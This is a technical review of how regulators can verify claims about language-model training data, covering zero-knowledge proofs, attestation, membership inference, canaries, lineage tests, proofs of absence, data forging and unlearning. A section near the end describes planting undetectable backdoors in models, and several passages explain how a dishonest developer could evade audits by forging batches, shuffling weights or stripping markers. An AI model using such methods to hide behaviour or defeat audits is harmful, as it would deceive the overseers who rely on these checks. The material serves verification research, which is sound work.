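By these figures, a step costs about 1,000 dollars to train, so a verifier allowed to see everything could replay it for roughly that amount. Proving the step while keeping the details secret costs 14 times as much. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set out to beat an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. If the new estimate is right, the improvement is very large, but it depends on sampling both the steps and the entries in each matrix.

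The trainer also has to keep the weights as evidence. One copy takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. The auditor must challenge a step before the trainer deletes its weights, unless the trainer can recreate them exactly from an older checkpoint. A run of this size might also have a hundred to a thousand silent hardware errors, in which a chip computes a wrong value without warning, so a failed check would be as open to dispute as a mismatch in replay.

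Several parts of modern training are outside the basic design:

- In mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, a router decides which weights process each token. The proof would have to cover those decisions, but the basic design assumes that the operations are known in advance.
- In reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to cover the sampling of the model's answers and the reward.
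- The network device can't observe traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.
- Runs spread over several data centres use links that different organisations control.

The greatest technical risk is in proving the backward pass. Kaizen proved backpropagation for a model with ten million parameters, but nobody has done so for a language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to rethink the protocol. The 36-month target therefore depends on unsolved research as well as engineering.

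### Proofs compared with hardware attestation

Allen and colleagues classify TEEs and cryptographic proofs as two kinds of "trusted computer", because each can certify that an output came from a given program and input. The two differ mainly in what the verifier must trust and how much of a real training run they can cover.

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof of training |
|---|---|---|
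| Trust | The chip, its maker, the signing key and the reviewers of the software | Cryptographic assumptions and the reviewers of the proof software |
| Cost | At most 5.6% more training time in PAL\*M's tests on one GPU | About 15 minutes per iteration for ten million parameters |
| Secrecy | The data can stay private, but a reviewer has to read the code | The data and weights stay private, and sometimes the procedure too |
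| Coverage | Any program that the machine can run | Only operations that the proof system supports |
| A developer who breaks the chip | Can forge any record | Gains no way to prove a false claim |

The last row is the best reason to pursue proofs, because a stolen signing key can't be used to prove a false claim. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make attestation chips, which complicates a treaty between states that don't trust those companies. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

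Their own system still needs a physical network device, because a proof can establish that a computation is correct without establishing that it ran on a particular cluster or that the cluster did nothing else. The auditor relies on the device to establish both, and has to prevent the trainer from tampering with it or running cables around it.

So far, researchers have shown that attestation, but not zero-knowledge proofs, can cover every step of a language-model training run with modest overhead, though only in small tests. As with replay, a sensible combination would use signed records for every step and proofs for a few steps chosen at random. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines the two differently, using a TEE to attest the software that selects the data and a proof to cover the arithmetic. It reports a TEE overhead of 3 to 6 percent.

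### Committed bytes and their meaning

Even a perfect proof of training does not close the semantic gap, because the equation θ = Train(D, P, s) can hold for a corpus of nerve-agent recipes as well as for one of medical textbooks. Zero knowledge also prevents the verifier from inspecting the data to tell which was used.

A proof can establish more about the objective, but only if the procedure is public. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the description of the training step may stay secret. The auditor then learns that the trainer followed the same description throughout, but not what the training rewards. To reveal that, the trainer would have to disclose the relevant part of the description or prove a stated property of it, such as the absence of a reinforcement-learning phase.

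Developers can add properties of the data to a proof in the same way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a sample of the committed records inside the proof, to show that it flags less than a certain share of the sample. With Hoeffding's inequality, the statistical method they use, the sample would need about 1.5 million records to show with 95 percent confidence that the share the classifier would flag among all committed records is at most a tenth of a percentage point higher. The trainer would have to prove a run of the classifier on each sampled record. The value of the result would depend on how much the classifier misses.

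Proving where the data came from is harder still. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can establish that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. For the same reason, a proof can't detect a false licence label, like the one on the pirated novel in the earlier example.

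## What the final weights reveal about the training data

Signed records, replay and zero-knowledge proofs all start from data the developer has declared. A verifier can also test the finished model for traces of data the developer left out. Once a hash ties the weights to the last training record, these tests, like replay, don't depend on the developer's chip.

The results are statistical, so a test will sometimes flag an honest developer. Much of the research is about how often this happens.

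### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Like the memorisation test on checkpoints, it relies on the model having a lower loss on text it trained on. But a model also has a low loss on any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice. To separate the two effects, a verifier can use reference models, which are similar models trained with or without the text in question. It then computes a likelihood ratio:

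Λ(x) = p( ℓ | trained with x ) / p( ℓ | trained without x )

where ℓ is the tested model's loss on the text x. Suppose that reference models trained without a document have losses of about 2.50 on it, and those trained with it have losses of about 2.40. In both groups the losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the tested model's loss is 2.41, Λ is about 5, meaning that this loss is five times as likely if the model trained on the document. The verifier flags the document if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold.

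Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random text from the training data (a member) than to a random text from outside it (a non-member). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Early tests of whether a document was in a language model's training data did little better than guessing. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five such tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 (0.5 is chance) for every type of text except code from GitHub. One reason is that these models are trained on most documents only about once, among a vast number of others. Another is that documents held out of training overlap with the training data. On average, 39 percent of the seven-word sequences in the held-out arXiv papers also appeared in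 the training set.

Duan and colleagues also explained why earlier studies reported much better results. Those studies used texts published after the model's training cutoff as their non-members, so a test could do well just by telling newer texts from older ones.

The tests may still have been too weak, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models, the largest with a billion parameters, and applied the likelihood ratio. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Repetition raised it considerably, from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

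Fine-tuning data is easier to detect because the dataset is small and the model may be trained on it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) looks at tokens that the model predicts wrongly and checks whether it still gives the correct token an unusually high probability. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this test identified 66.3 percent of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1 percent of texts outside the training set. The best earlier method identified 17.5 percent of the training examples.

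### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much of a trace one document leaves in a realistic training run. It used OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which had published the data, the code and the order of the records.

1. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matching each pair by source, length and difficulty.
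2. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to add to the training data.
3. They repeated the model's second training stage, which covers 50 billion tokens, with the chosen documents in place of some of the original data.
4. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had the same seed and the same data everywhere else.

A single training pass over a new document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2 percent on average, relative to its partner. The added document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs.

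This was rarely enough to identify an individual document. Even with an almost perfect reference model, the AUC was 0.767, and the test caught 3.8 percent of members while wrongly flagging 1 percent of non-members. Detection improved with repetition. The share of arXiv papers caught rose from 6 percent with one copy to 14 percent with two, 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight, although the last few figures come from only about 100 pairs each.

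Much of the trace faded as training continued. Documents the model trained on early in the stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. A verifier with intermediate checkpoints can avoid this problem by testing each document right after the model trained on it, as in the memorisation test from Choi and colleagues. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left 89 percent of the average effect in place.

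Tests on collections of documents worked much better. With 13 matched pairs and a 5 percent false-positive rate, a test had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Collection tests usefully complement replay because a verifier who suspects that the model trained on a particular set of a few dozen documents can test for that set directly.

The verifier needs a good reference model and comparable documents that the developer did not use. The test needed only 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, but 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before the stage. The choice of comparison documents matters more. Adding arXiv papers to the training data made the model better at predicting all arXiv papers, including ones it was not trained on. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused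 posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

### Base rates

A false-positive rate of 1 percent sounds low, but a verifier who flags a document needs to know something else, which is the chance that the flag is correct. This depends on π, the share of tested documents that really were in the training data:

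share of flags that are correct = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the test correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Suppose a regulator tests 100,000 documents at the rates from the OLMo experiment, a TPR of 3.8 percent and an FPR of 1 percent.

| Documents actually used | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
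|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.2%) | About 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 (50%) | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

In the first case, the regulator would have about a thousand flagged documents and could not tell which eight were flagged correctly. A better version of the test used a separate threshold for each type of document and caught 31.4 percent of the documents used in training. Even then, if 0.2 percent of the documents had been used, only about 6 percent of the flags would be correct.

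A regulator is in a better position if it already suspects only a few documents, because π is higher. For example, a leaked email might mention a particular dataset. The test can then add to other evidence, but it's a poor way to search for undeclared documents.

### Why the false-positive rate is hard to establish

The calculation assumes that the regulator knows the false-positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider can't establish it for a commercial model. The rate is the probability that the test would flag document x if the developer had trained the same model without x:

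FPR = Pr( test flags x | developer trained without x )

To estimate this directly, someone would have to retrain the model many times without x. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford the computing power anyway. Zhang and colleagues examine the usual shortcuts and find a flaw in each:

- An outsider can measure how often the test flags documents published after the training cutoff. But such documents may differ from x in topic and style, as in the early studies of language models.
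- Comparing documents from just before and just after the cutoff reduces these differences. However, the developer may have collected some sources long before the official cutoff, and the method can't be used for older documents.
- An author can compare a published text with unpublished drafts. But publication affects what other people write, so the model may recognise the published version from other sources.

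To illustrate the last problem, they imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction that mention Harry Potter.

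Near-copies cause similar errors. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on news articles that several outlets had published in slightly different versions. They set the membership test's threshold so that it wrongly flagged an article as training data 1 percent of the time when the model had seen no version of it. When a model had trained only on another version, the test wrongly flagged the absent version 99.7 percent of the time.

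A small number of near-copies can therefore sharply raise the false-positive rate. If one in ten of the absent documents has a near-copy in the training data, the overall rate is about 10.9 percent (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%). Removing near-copies before training didn't solve the problem, because versions different enough to pass the filter still caused false flags. Paraphrases that shared few words with the original caused far fewer false flags, with a rate of about 10 percent when the threshold was set for 5 percent.

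Regulators have an advantage over these outsiders if the developer has committed to its dataset. They can then ask whether the declared data and procedure could have produced the model, and someone with access to both can check by training reference models. In the OLMo experiment, the second training stage used only about 1 percent of the model's total training tokens, so repeating a late stage may be practical even when repeating the whole run isn't.

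Near-copies also matter less to a regulator than to an author suing over one exact text. The regulator can search the declared dataset for the document and anything close to it. If neither is there, but the test shows that the model was trained on some version, the declaration is probably incomplete. Liu and colleagues detected this kind of exposure with an AUC of 0.98, but they tested fine-tuned models, and the trace would be fainter after a single pass over the text in pretraining.

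### Canaries and watermarks

A data owner can avoid having to estimate the false-positive rate by planting a random string, called a canary, in the data before anyone collects it. For example, a news site might hide a random nine-digit number in the code of a web page, where a web crawler will copy it but readers won't see it.

To test a model later, the owner computes its loss on the real number and on all the other numbers the site could have picked. If the model never trained on the canary, the real number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss. The probability that it is among the k lowest by chance is at most

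FPR ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible canaries. With a billion possible numbers, a place among the lowest thousand would happen by chance at most once in a million times. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody needs to retrain the model or know its other data to calculate this. The owner must choose the canary at random, and the choice must not affect anything else in the training data. The owner should also commit to the number beforehand, or it could pick whichever one the model happened to favour.

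A watermark spreads the marker through ordinary text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and has a language model write or rephrase the text with slightly more green words than usual. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which the owner can test for with the key. Zhang and colleagues report that this can work even if only 5 percent of the training text is watermarked.

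They also accept verbatim extraction as sound evidence. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long and distinctive passage, the model is very unlikely to have written it by chance. But most training text can't be extracted this way. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 documents that their test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were. It would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of getting the model to reproduce even the easiest of these.

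A regulator could use canaries to mark a restricted dataset before releasing it to approved laboratories. If a canary later showed up in a model whose declared data excluded that dataset, the regulator would have strong evidence of a false declaration, with a known error rate. Someone would still have to check whether copied pages had spread the canary to other websites.

The formula limits false positives but not false negatives. A model may learn too little from a canary it reads once, and a developer can remove hidden or random-looking strings while keeping the rest of the page. Removing a watermark takes more work because the developer has to rewrite the text. Neither method helps with data already circulating without a marker.

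### Reconstructing data from the weights

Membership inference requires the verifier to have a candidate text. Haim and colleagues (2022) tried to recover training data without a candidate, by searching for inputs that would account for the trained weights of small image classifiers. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this search adjusts the inputs gradually, which is possible for pixel brightness but not for words.

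Their own method, SELECT, instead looks for useful training examples in a large pool of public text. It requires the weights from before fine-tuning, θ₀, and from after it, θ_f. Each document x receives the score

score(x) = ∇ log p( x ; θ₀ ) · ( θ_f − θ₀ )

The first factor is the direction a training step on x would push the original weights, and the second is the direction they actually moved. A high score means the two directions agree. The best-scoring documents tend to resemble each other, so SELECT adds documents one at a time, choosing each for its contribution to the combined direction. It also repeats the calculation at points between θ₀ and θ_f.

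In one test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news stories into four topics. SELECT then chose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, none of which were in the real training data, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. A new model trained on these passages reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for the real data.

SELECT is more useful for imitating a model than for finding out what it trained on. In tests on Llama models fine-tuned on general web text, SELECT's choices again worked much better as training data than random ones, but they were hardly any closer to the real data on either of the two similarity measures. Quite different datasets can move a model's weights in nearly the same direction, so a verifier could use SELECT to get an idea of the topic or task, but not to show that a developer used a particular document.

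### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

Lineage tests can often detect when a developer who claims to have started from random weights actually started from an existing model. The tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) rely on the order of the hidden units in a layer being arbitrary. Swapping units 5 and 900, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output.

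When two models start from separate random weights, unit 5 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 5 of the other than to resemble unit 900. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in their original positions. The test matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely their positions agree. For independent models, any agreement is due to chance, so the test has an exact false-positive rate regardless of what data either model trained on.

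Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. The developers of one model had copied the original weights and then trained it on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

A dishonest developer could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after training. A second test, designed to withstand shuffling, matches the two models' units twice, using two different signals that each unit computes. Shuffling moves both signals together, so the two sets of matches still agree if the models are related. The second test has no proven error rate, but it worked on all the related pairs, even after single layers had been retrained from scratch.

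Other groups have reported similar success. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, perfectly separated a model's descendants from independent models and from models that had only learned to imitate its output. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared small samples of the weights, so a verifier can check a 7-billion-parameter model by downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. For a model made by averaging others, their tool estimated the proportions to within about 0.01.

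For these tests, the verifier needs the ancestor's weights or a fingerprint of them. If the developer started from one of its own unreleased models, a search of public models will find nothing. Regulators could require developers to deposit fingerprints of their internal models, although a developer could leave a model out.

Two models can share training data without sharing an ancestor. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different starting weights, and their tests correctly classified the models as independent. The tests would also classify a model trained on another model's answers as independent, even though it may have inherited a great deal from that model. *TokenPrint* (2026) may help detect shared data. It reports a similarity score of 0.48 for pairs of independent models trained on identical data, compared with 0.22 for models with no documented relationship.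 Models fine-tuned from the same base scored 0.39, so the score alone doesn't establish whether two models share data or an ancestor.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Better tests may overcome some of these problems, but they also face a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide some behaviours from any practical test.

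Their first method uses a digital signature scheme. The trainer modifies a model so that it gives whatever output the trainer wants when the input contains a valid signature, and behaves normally otherwise. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature, so a verifier who can only query the model has essentially no chance of triggering the backdoor. But a verifier with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

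The second method works even against a verifier who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model than a language model, one that learns from randomly generated features of its input. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

This is a strong reason for attesting the source of randomness as well as the data and code, or for deriving the seed from the dataset as Choi and colleagues do. The theorem means that passing every inspection can't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. It doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that nobody can remove one without finding it.

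### Which attested claims the weights can test

Tests on the weights are better at exposing a false declaration than at confirming a true one. A single lineage match or canary can contradict a signed training history, but a true history and a carefully falsified one may both pass every test.

| Attested claim | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training began from random weights | A lineage match with an earlier model | Weak: no match with any model that the verifier has |
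| Training began from model M | No lineage match with M, even in a test that allows for shuffling | A lineage match with M |
| The run used dataset D | Weak: no trace of D, since one reading may leave little | A collection test, or canaries planted in D |
| The declared dataset is complete | A trace of a collection, canary or long passage from outside it | None that covers data nobody thought to test for |
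| The model has no hidden behaviour | An input that triggers one | None, because of the undetectability theorem |
| The developer had a licence for the data | None | None |

Improving these tests would not change the last row, because a licensed copy of a novel and a pirated one can contain the same words and so produce the same weights.

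## Showing that a corpus was never used

Tests on a finished model can expose an undeclared corpus, but a model that passes them may still have trained on it. To show that it left a corpus out, a developer has to list everything the training program read and show that the corpus isn't on the list. How hard this is depends on what "never used" means.

Let C be the corpus in question, such as a novelist's books, a set of papers on dangerous viruses or a benchmark's test questions. A developer who denies training on C could be making any of four claims:

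| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| No exact record | The trainer read a record identical to one in C |
| No near-copy | The trainer read an excerpt from C, or a version with small changes such as different spacing |
| No derivative | The trainer read a summary or translation of C, or text by a model that had trained on C |
| No influence | The model differs from the one the developer would have produced without C |

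"No influence" can be true even if the trainer read C, for example if it skipped the update, as Marin's trainer sometimes did. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly notes that, for image models, a record's presence in a dataset doesn't imply that it materially influenced the model. The claim can also be false when the trainer read nothing from C. For example, if a developer trains ten models without using a benchmark's questions and then releases the one with the best score on that benchmark, the questions determined which model the public got.

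A copyright holder needs at least "no near-copy", because a text with different spacing is still a copy. Copyright generally covers translations and adaptations too, but not facts or ideas, so a novelist can't demand that the training set exclude book reviews. Some holders care more about what the model produces. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) examines "near access-free" models, which produce outputs with about the same probabilities as a model trained without the work. It proves that users can still get verbatim copies from such a model, for instance by using several prompts. It also proves that training with differential privacy gives stronger protection, even though the work stays in the training data.

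A biosecurity regulator needs the "no derivative" claim, since a good summary of a dangerous laboratory method is about as harmful as the original paper. Even that may be too little, because the regulator wants to exclude a whole topic, and a list of files wouldn't cover another laboratory's independent description of the same method.

A benchmark author also needs "no derivative", because a translated question can reveal the same answer. The author needs "no influence" as well, to rule out that a model was chosen by its score on the benchmark.

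### A proof from two neighbours

"No exact record" has a short proof. The developer hashes every record, sorts the hashes and builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list. Real hashes are much longer, but two digits are enough to show how this works. Suppose eight records have these hashes:

07, 19, 23, 38, 52, 64, 71, 90

The verifier wants to know whether the list includes a record from C whose hash is 45.

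1. The developer supplies the hashes 38 and 52, each with the three other hashes needed to recompute the root.
2. The verifier recomputes the root from each and compares it with the committed one.
3. Each proof also shows whether to turn left or right at every level of the tree. From these turns, the verifier works out that 38 is in position 4 and 52 is in position 5.
4. Because 45 lies between two neighbouring entries, a sorted list has no room for it.

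With a billion records, the two proofs contain 60 hashes, or 1,920 bytes. Proving that 10,000 records are absent would take about 19 megabytes.

The verifier must also know that the list is sorted. A developer who had trained on the record could build the tree over 07, 19, 23, 38, 52, 64, 71, 45, and all four steps would still succeed. Measured code therefore has to sort the list, or a zero-knowledge proof has to show that it is sorted. Alternatively, the developer can use a huge, mostly empty tree in which every possible hash has its own place, and prove that the place for 45 is empty. The verifier then doesn't need to check the order.

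The proof also reveals the neighbouring hashes, so anyone who has a file with the hash 38 learns that the developer used it. Adding a secret random string to each record before hashing would hide this, but then the verifier couldn't work out where a record from C belongs. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a solution by Micali, Rabin and Kilian called zero-knowledge sets. It uses a mostly empty tree to prove whether an item is in a committed set without revealing anything about the other items.

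*Training Witnesses* lets a verifier ask whether the run used a sample or whether it left the sample out. Its protection against a false claim of exclusion works only if the verifier has the training data, so a verifier with only the weights can't rely on that protection.

### What exact matching misses

If the developer's copy of the record had one extra space, its hash might be 71 instead of 45. The proof that 45 is absent would be valid even though the model had trained on the text.

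Splitting text causes the same problem. If a loader cuts a novel into sequences, no record matches the whole novel, so a developer who trained on every page could prove that the novel's hash is absent. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that this dependence on exact matches may largely restrict cryptographic disclosure to data with one fixed form, such as metadata and timestamps.

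A measured program could catch lightly edited copies of C by comparing the text before whole records are hashed. It could split C into overlapping runs of 13 words, ignoring punctuation and spacing, and keep a short hash of each run in protected memory. It would then read the training corpus once and remove any document that shares more than a few runs with C. A 1,000-word document has 988 such runs, and changing one word alters at most 13 of them, so at least 975 still match. For ten million words of C, 8-byte hashes would take about 80 megabytes.

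A developer could defeat this filter by changing every thirteenth word. The filter would also miss translations and most summaries. Software that compares meanings can catch some of these, but like the attested classifiers described earlier, it has error rates that someone must measure.

A match doesn't always mean that the corpus contains the whole work, since a review may quote two paragraphs of a novel. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats passages extracted from models with undisclosed training data as evidence that the models trained on those passages, but not as evidence that they trained on the whole books.

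The filter needs a copy of C, whose owner may want to keep it secret. The owner can send C to the measured program over an encrypted connection, but a developer who has broken the chip's security could read it. A benchmark author might accept that risk, but a government with a collection of dangerous laboratory methods probably wouldn't.

### Comparing two private datasets

Private set intersection protocols let two parties find the records they have in common without showing each other the rest. According to Sharma, the fastest can compare sets of a million records in under six seconds. But both parties have to be online at the same time, and the protocols produce nothing that a regulator could check later. The developer could also enter a different dataset from the one it trained on.

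Sharma's thesis addresses these weaknesses for a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The bank might breach data-protection law by giving the records to an auditor.

1. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records, built as a zero-knowledge set.
2. The company commits to its own training data and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each training step.
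3. The auditor checks the steps, then looks up each training record in the bank's committed set. Each lookup comes with a proof that the record is or isn't there.

The protocol covers only linear and logistic regression. Sharma tested it on credit-card data with up to 256 records and 23 features. At the largest size, the company took about 3 seconds to prove each training step, and the auditor took half a second to check it. Each lookup added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds. In tests with different mixtures of the bank's data and other data, the protocol identified every record from the bank and matched none of the others.

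For a corpus of 15 billion documents, the lookups alone would require 300 terabytes of proofs and more than two years on one machine, though many machines could share the work. Proving the training of a language model would take far more computation.

The protocol also has a security gap. The training proof uses commitments to the columns of the data table, such as everyone's income, while the lookups use commitments to the rows, one per customer, and nothing yet ensures that the two contain the same data. A company could therefore train on columns of stolen data and show the auditor rows of clean data. Sharma calls closing this gap the top priority for future work. The lookups also require exact matches, so a company could avoid them by changing one digit in each stolen record.

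### Is the list complete?

If the developer deletes 45 from the list before building the tree, the proof of absence still succeeds, so the proof is only as good as the evidence that the list is complete. For text that passes through the loader, measured software can supply this evidence by signing the root of the sorted tree together with the multiset hash of what the loader read, but C can reach a model in other ways.

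If training starts from existing weights, the list has to include everything that went into them. Ansari describes several ways to reuse an older model, including distillation, in which a new model learns from the older one's outputs, and expansion, which adds parameters to a trained model. He is concerned that developers could use these methods to avoid compute thresholds, but the methods would also keep C off the new run's list.

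To rule out derivatives of C, the verifier also needs a list for every model that wrote some of the training text, and most public models have none. Scraped web pages contain text from unidentified models, so a developer with perfect records of its own work still couldn't trace every derivative.

*Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model was trained on synthetic data from one known source. The tester trains a second model on that source's output and compares the two models' accuracy. If the suspect model is clearly less accurate, the tester concludes that it was not trained on the source's output. This is weak evidence, because a model can be less accurate for many other reasons.

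Tokenizer training is easy to overlook because it happens before the main run. Tokenizers usually give frequent strings their own tokens, so if C was in the tokenizer's training data, a name that is rare elsewhere but common in C might become a single token. The effect is small, and the developer can record the tokenizer's training data like any other input. Filters can also let C influence the model, because a classifier that removes dangerous biology has usually been trained on examples of it. If those examples came from C, then C affected which documents the model trained on, and a claim of "no influence" is false even if the filter removed all of C.

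In later stages of training, a model may search the web or call other tools, and the results become part of the text it learns from. No list written before the run can include them, so the program has to hash each result as it arrives. A finished product may also look up documents while answering users, so it could quote C word for word even though the model never trained on it.

A developer could also train the model outside the recorded run. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens from C takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. One GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 29 hours. The released weights would then have no matching training record, unless the developer forged one with a stolen signing key.

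Compute accounting might offer a further check. In a proposal that Ansari reviews, a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip counts the chip's operations, so that a developer can show it had no capacity left for undeclared work. But pretraining on 15 trillion tokens takes 150,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning in this example. To rule out that fine-tuning, the accounts would have to be accurate to within one part in 150,000 and cover every chip the developer could use. Ansari judges that this approach needs further research and development.

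### Can another dataset produce the same weights?

A developer that trained on C already has genuine checkpoints and needs to falsify only its record of the training data. In that record, it could replace each batch containing data from C with another batch that would change the weights in almost the same way. Researchers call this data forging.

A model with a single weight w shows how it works. Let the model predict wx for an input x with the correct answer y, and let the loss be ½(wx − y)². The gradient is

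(wx − y) · x

At w = 1, the records (x = 2, y = 1) and (x = 1, y = −1) both have a gradient of 2, so a verifier who saw only the two checkpoints couldn't tell which record the trainer had used. But at w = 2, the gradients are 6 and 3, so the forger would need a different replacement.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that training can reach the same weights with or without a given record. Their forger draws many random batches from the rest of the dataset and keeps the one whose update is closest to that of the original batch. This is easier than inventing a whole training transcript, as a thief must, because the forger has every real checkpoint and needs to replace only the batches that contain C. They conclude that neither the final weights nor the checkpoints can prove a record's absence. A developer can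 prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and someone outside has to check this.

By contrast, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same update. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently on a real checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method would have classified as forgeable. In a talk on this work, Baluta proposed using the test to settle artists' lawsuits over training data.

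Thudi and colleagues count a forgery as successful if its error is small, since a verifier with different hardware must tolerate some rounding, while Baluta and colleagues allow no error at all. In practice, a forgery succeeds if its errors are small enough for the verifier to mistake them for rounding.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error on four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. When they repeated the training steps of a small image classifier, the weights differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of GPU and 10⁻⁷ on another type. Deterministic settings eliminated the difference on the same type of GPU but raised it to 10⁻⁶ on the other. Forging a whole batch caused errors at least 10,000 times as large as the largest rounding error. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format,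 the forging errors were still about 100 times as large. A verifier who sets the tolerance carefully would catch these forgeries.

Replacing one record is easier in a large batch, because the other records hide the difference. With batches of 100 in bfloat16, Suliman and colleagues found that the forging error was sometimes no larger than rounding error. This is worrying because developers often train language models in bfloat16 with batches of thousands of sequences. The attack worked at some points in training and failed at others. This helps protect a record that is used many times, since the forger has to replace it every time, but developers may train a language model on most documents only once.

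Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, explain why random search usually fails. They consider all the data points whose gradient is within ε of the one the forger needs. Under certain assumptions, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d − r = 100 and ε = 0.01, this factor is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. However, a forger needs only one suitable record and can search for it deliberately. The theory also treats data as continuous, whereas text consists of separate tokens.

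Thudi and colleagues are right that the weights don't determine the dataset, since licensed and pirated copies of the same text produce the same update. But a forger has very few options if the verifier can replay the transcript exactly, and even fewer if the developer commits to each batch during the run. Forging starts from finished checkpoints, and by then the developer can't change the committed data.

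### What this means for unlearning

Forging matters most in machine unlearning, where a developer removes the effect of certain records from a trained model. A person might demand this under the European Union's right to erasure. The developer can retrain the model without the records, or save money by adjusting the weights to approximate a retrained model. If the same weights can arise with or without a record, inspecting the new weights can't establish that the developer removed its effect. A developer could even leave the model unchanged and use a forged transcript to claim to have retrained it.

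Testing a model's answers doesn't reliably show that a corpus was never used. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations. Output-based checks gave the wrong result about 97 percent of the time under this attack.

A proof of unlearning therefore has to cover the procedure. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the developer commits to the training set and to a list of deleted records. The developer then proves that the new training set is the old one minus those records, and that the new model was produced from it by the agreed procedure. Each person who asked for deletion gets a proof that their record is on the list. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning designed to resist forging. A proof about one committed record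 still doesn't cover a slightly different copy elsewhere in the training set.

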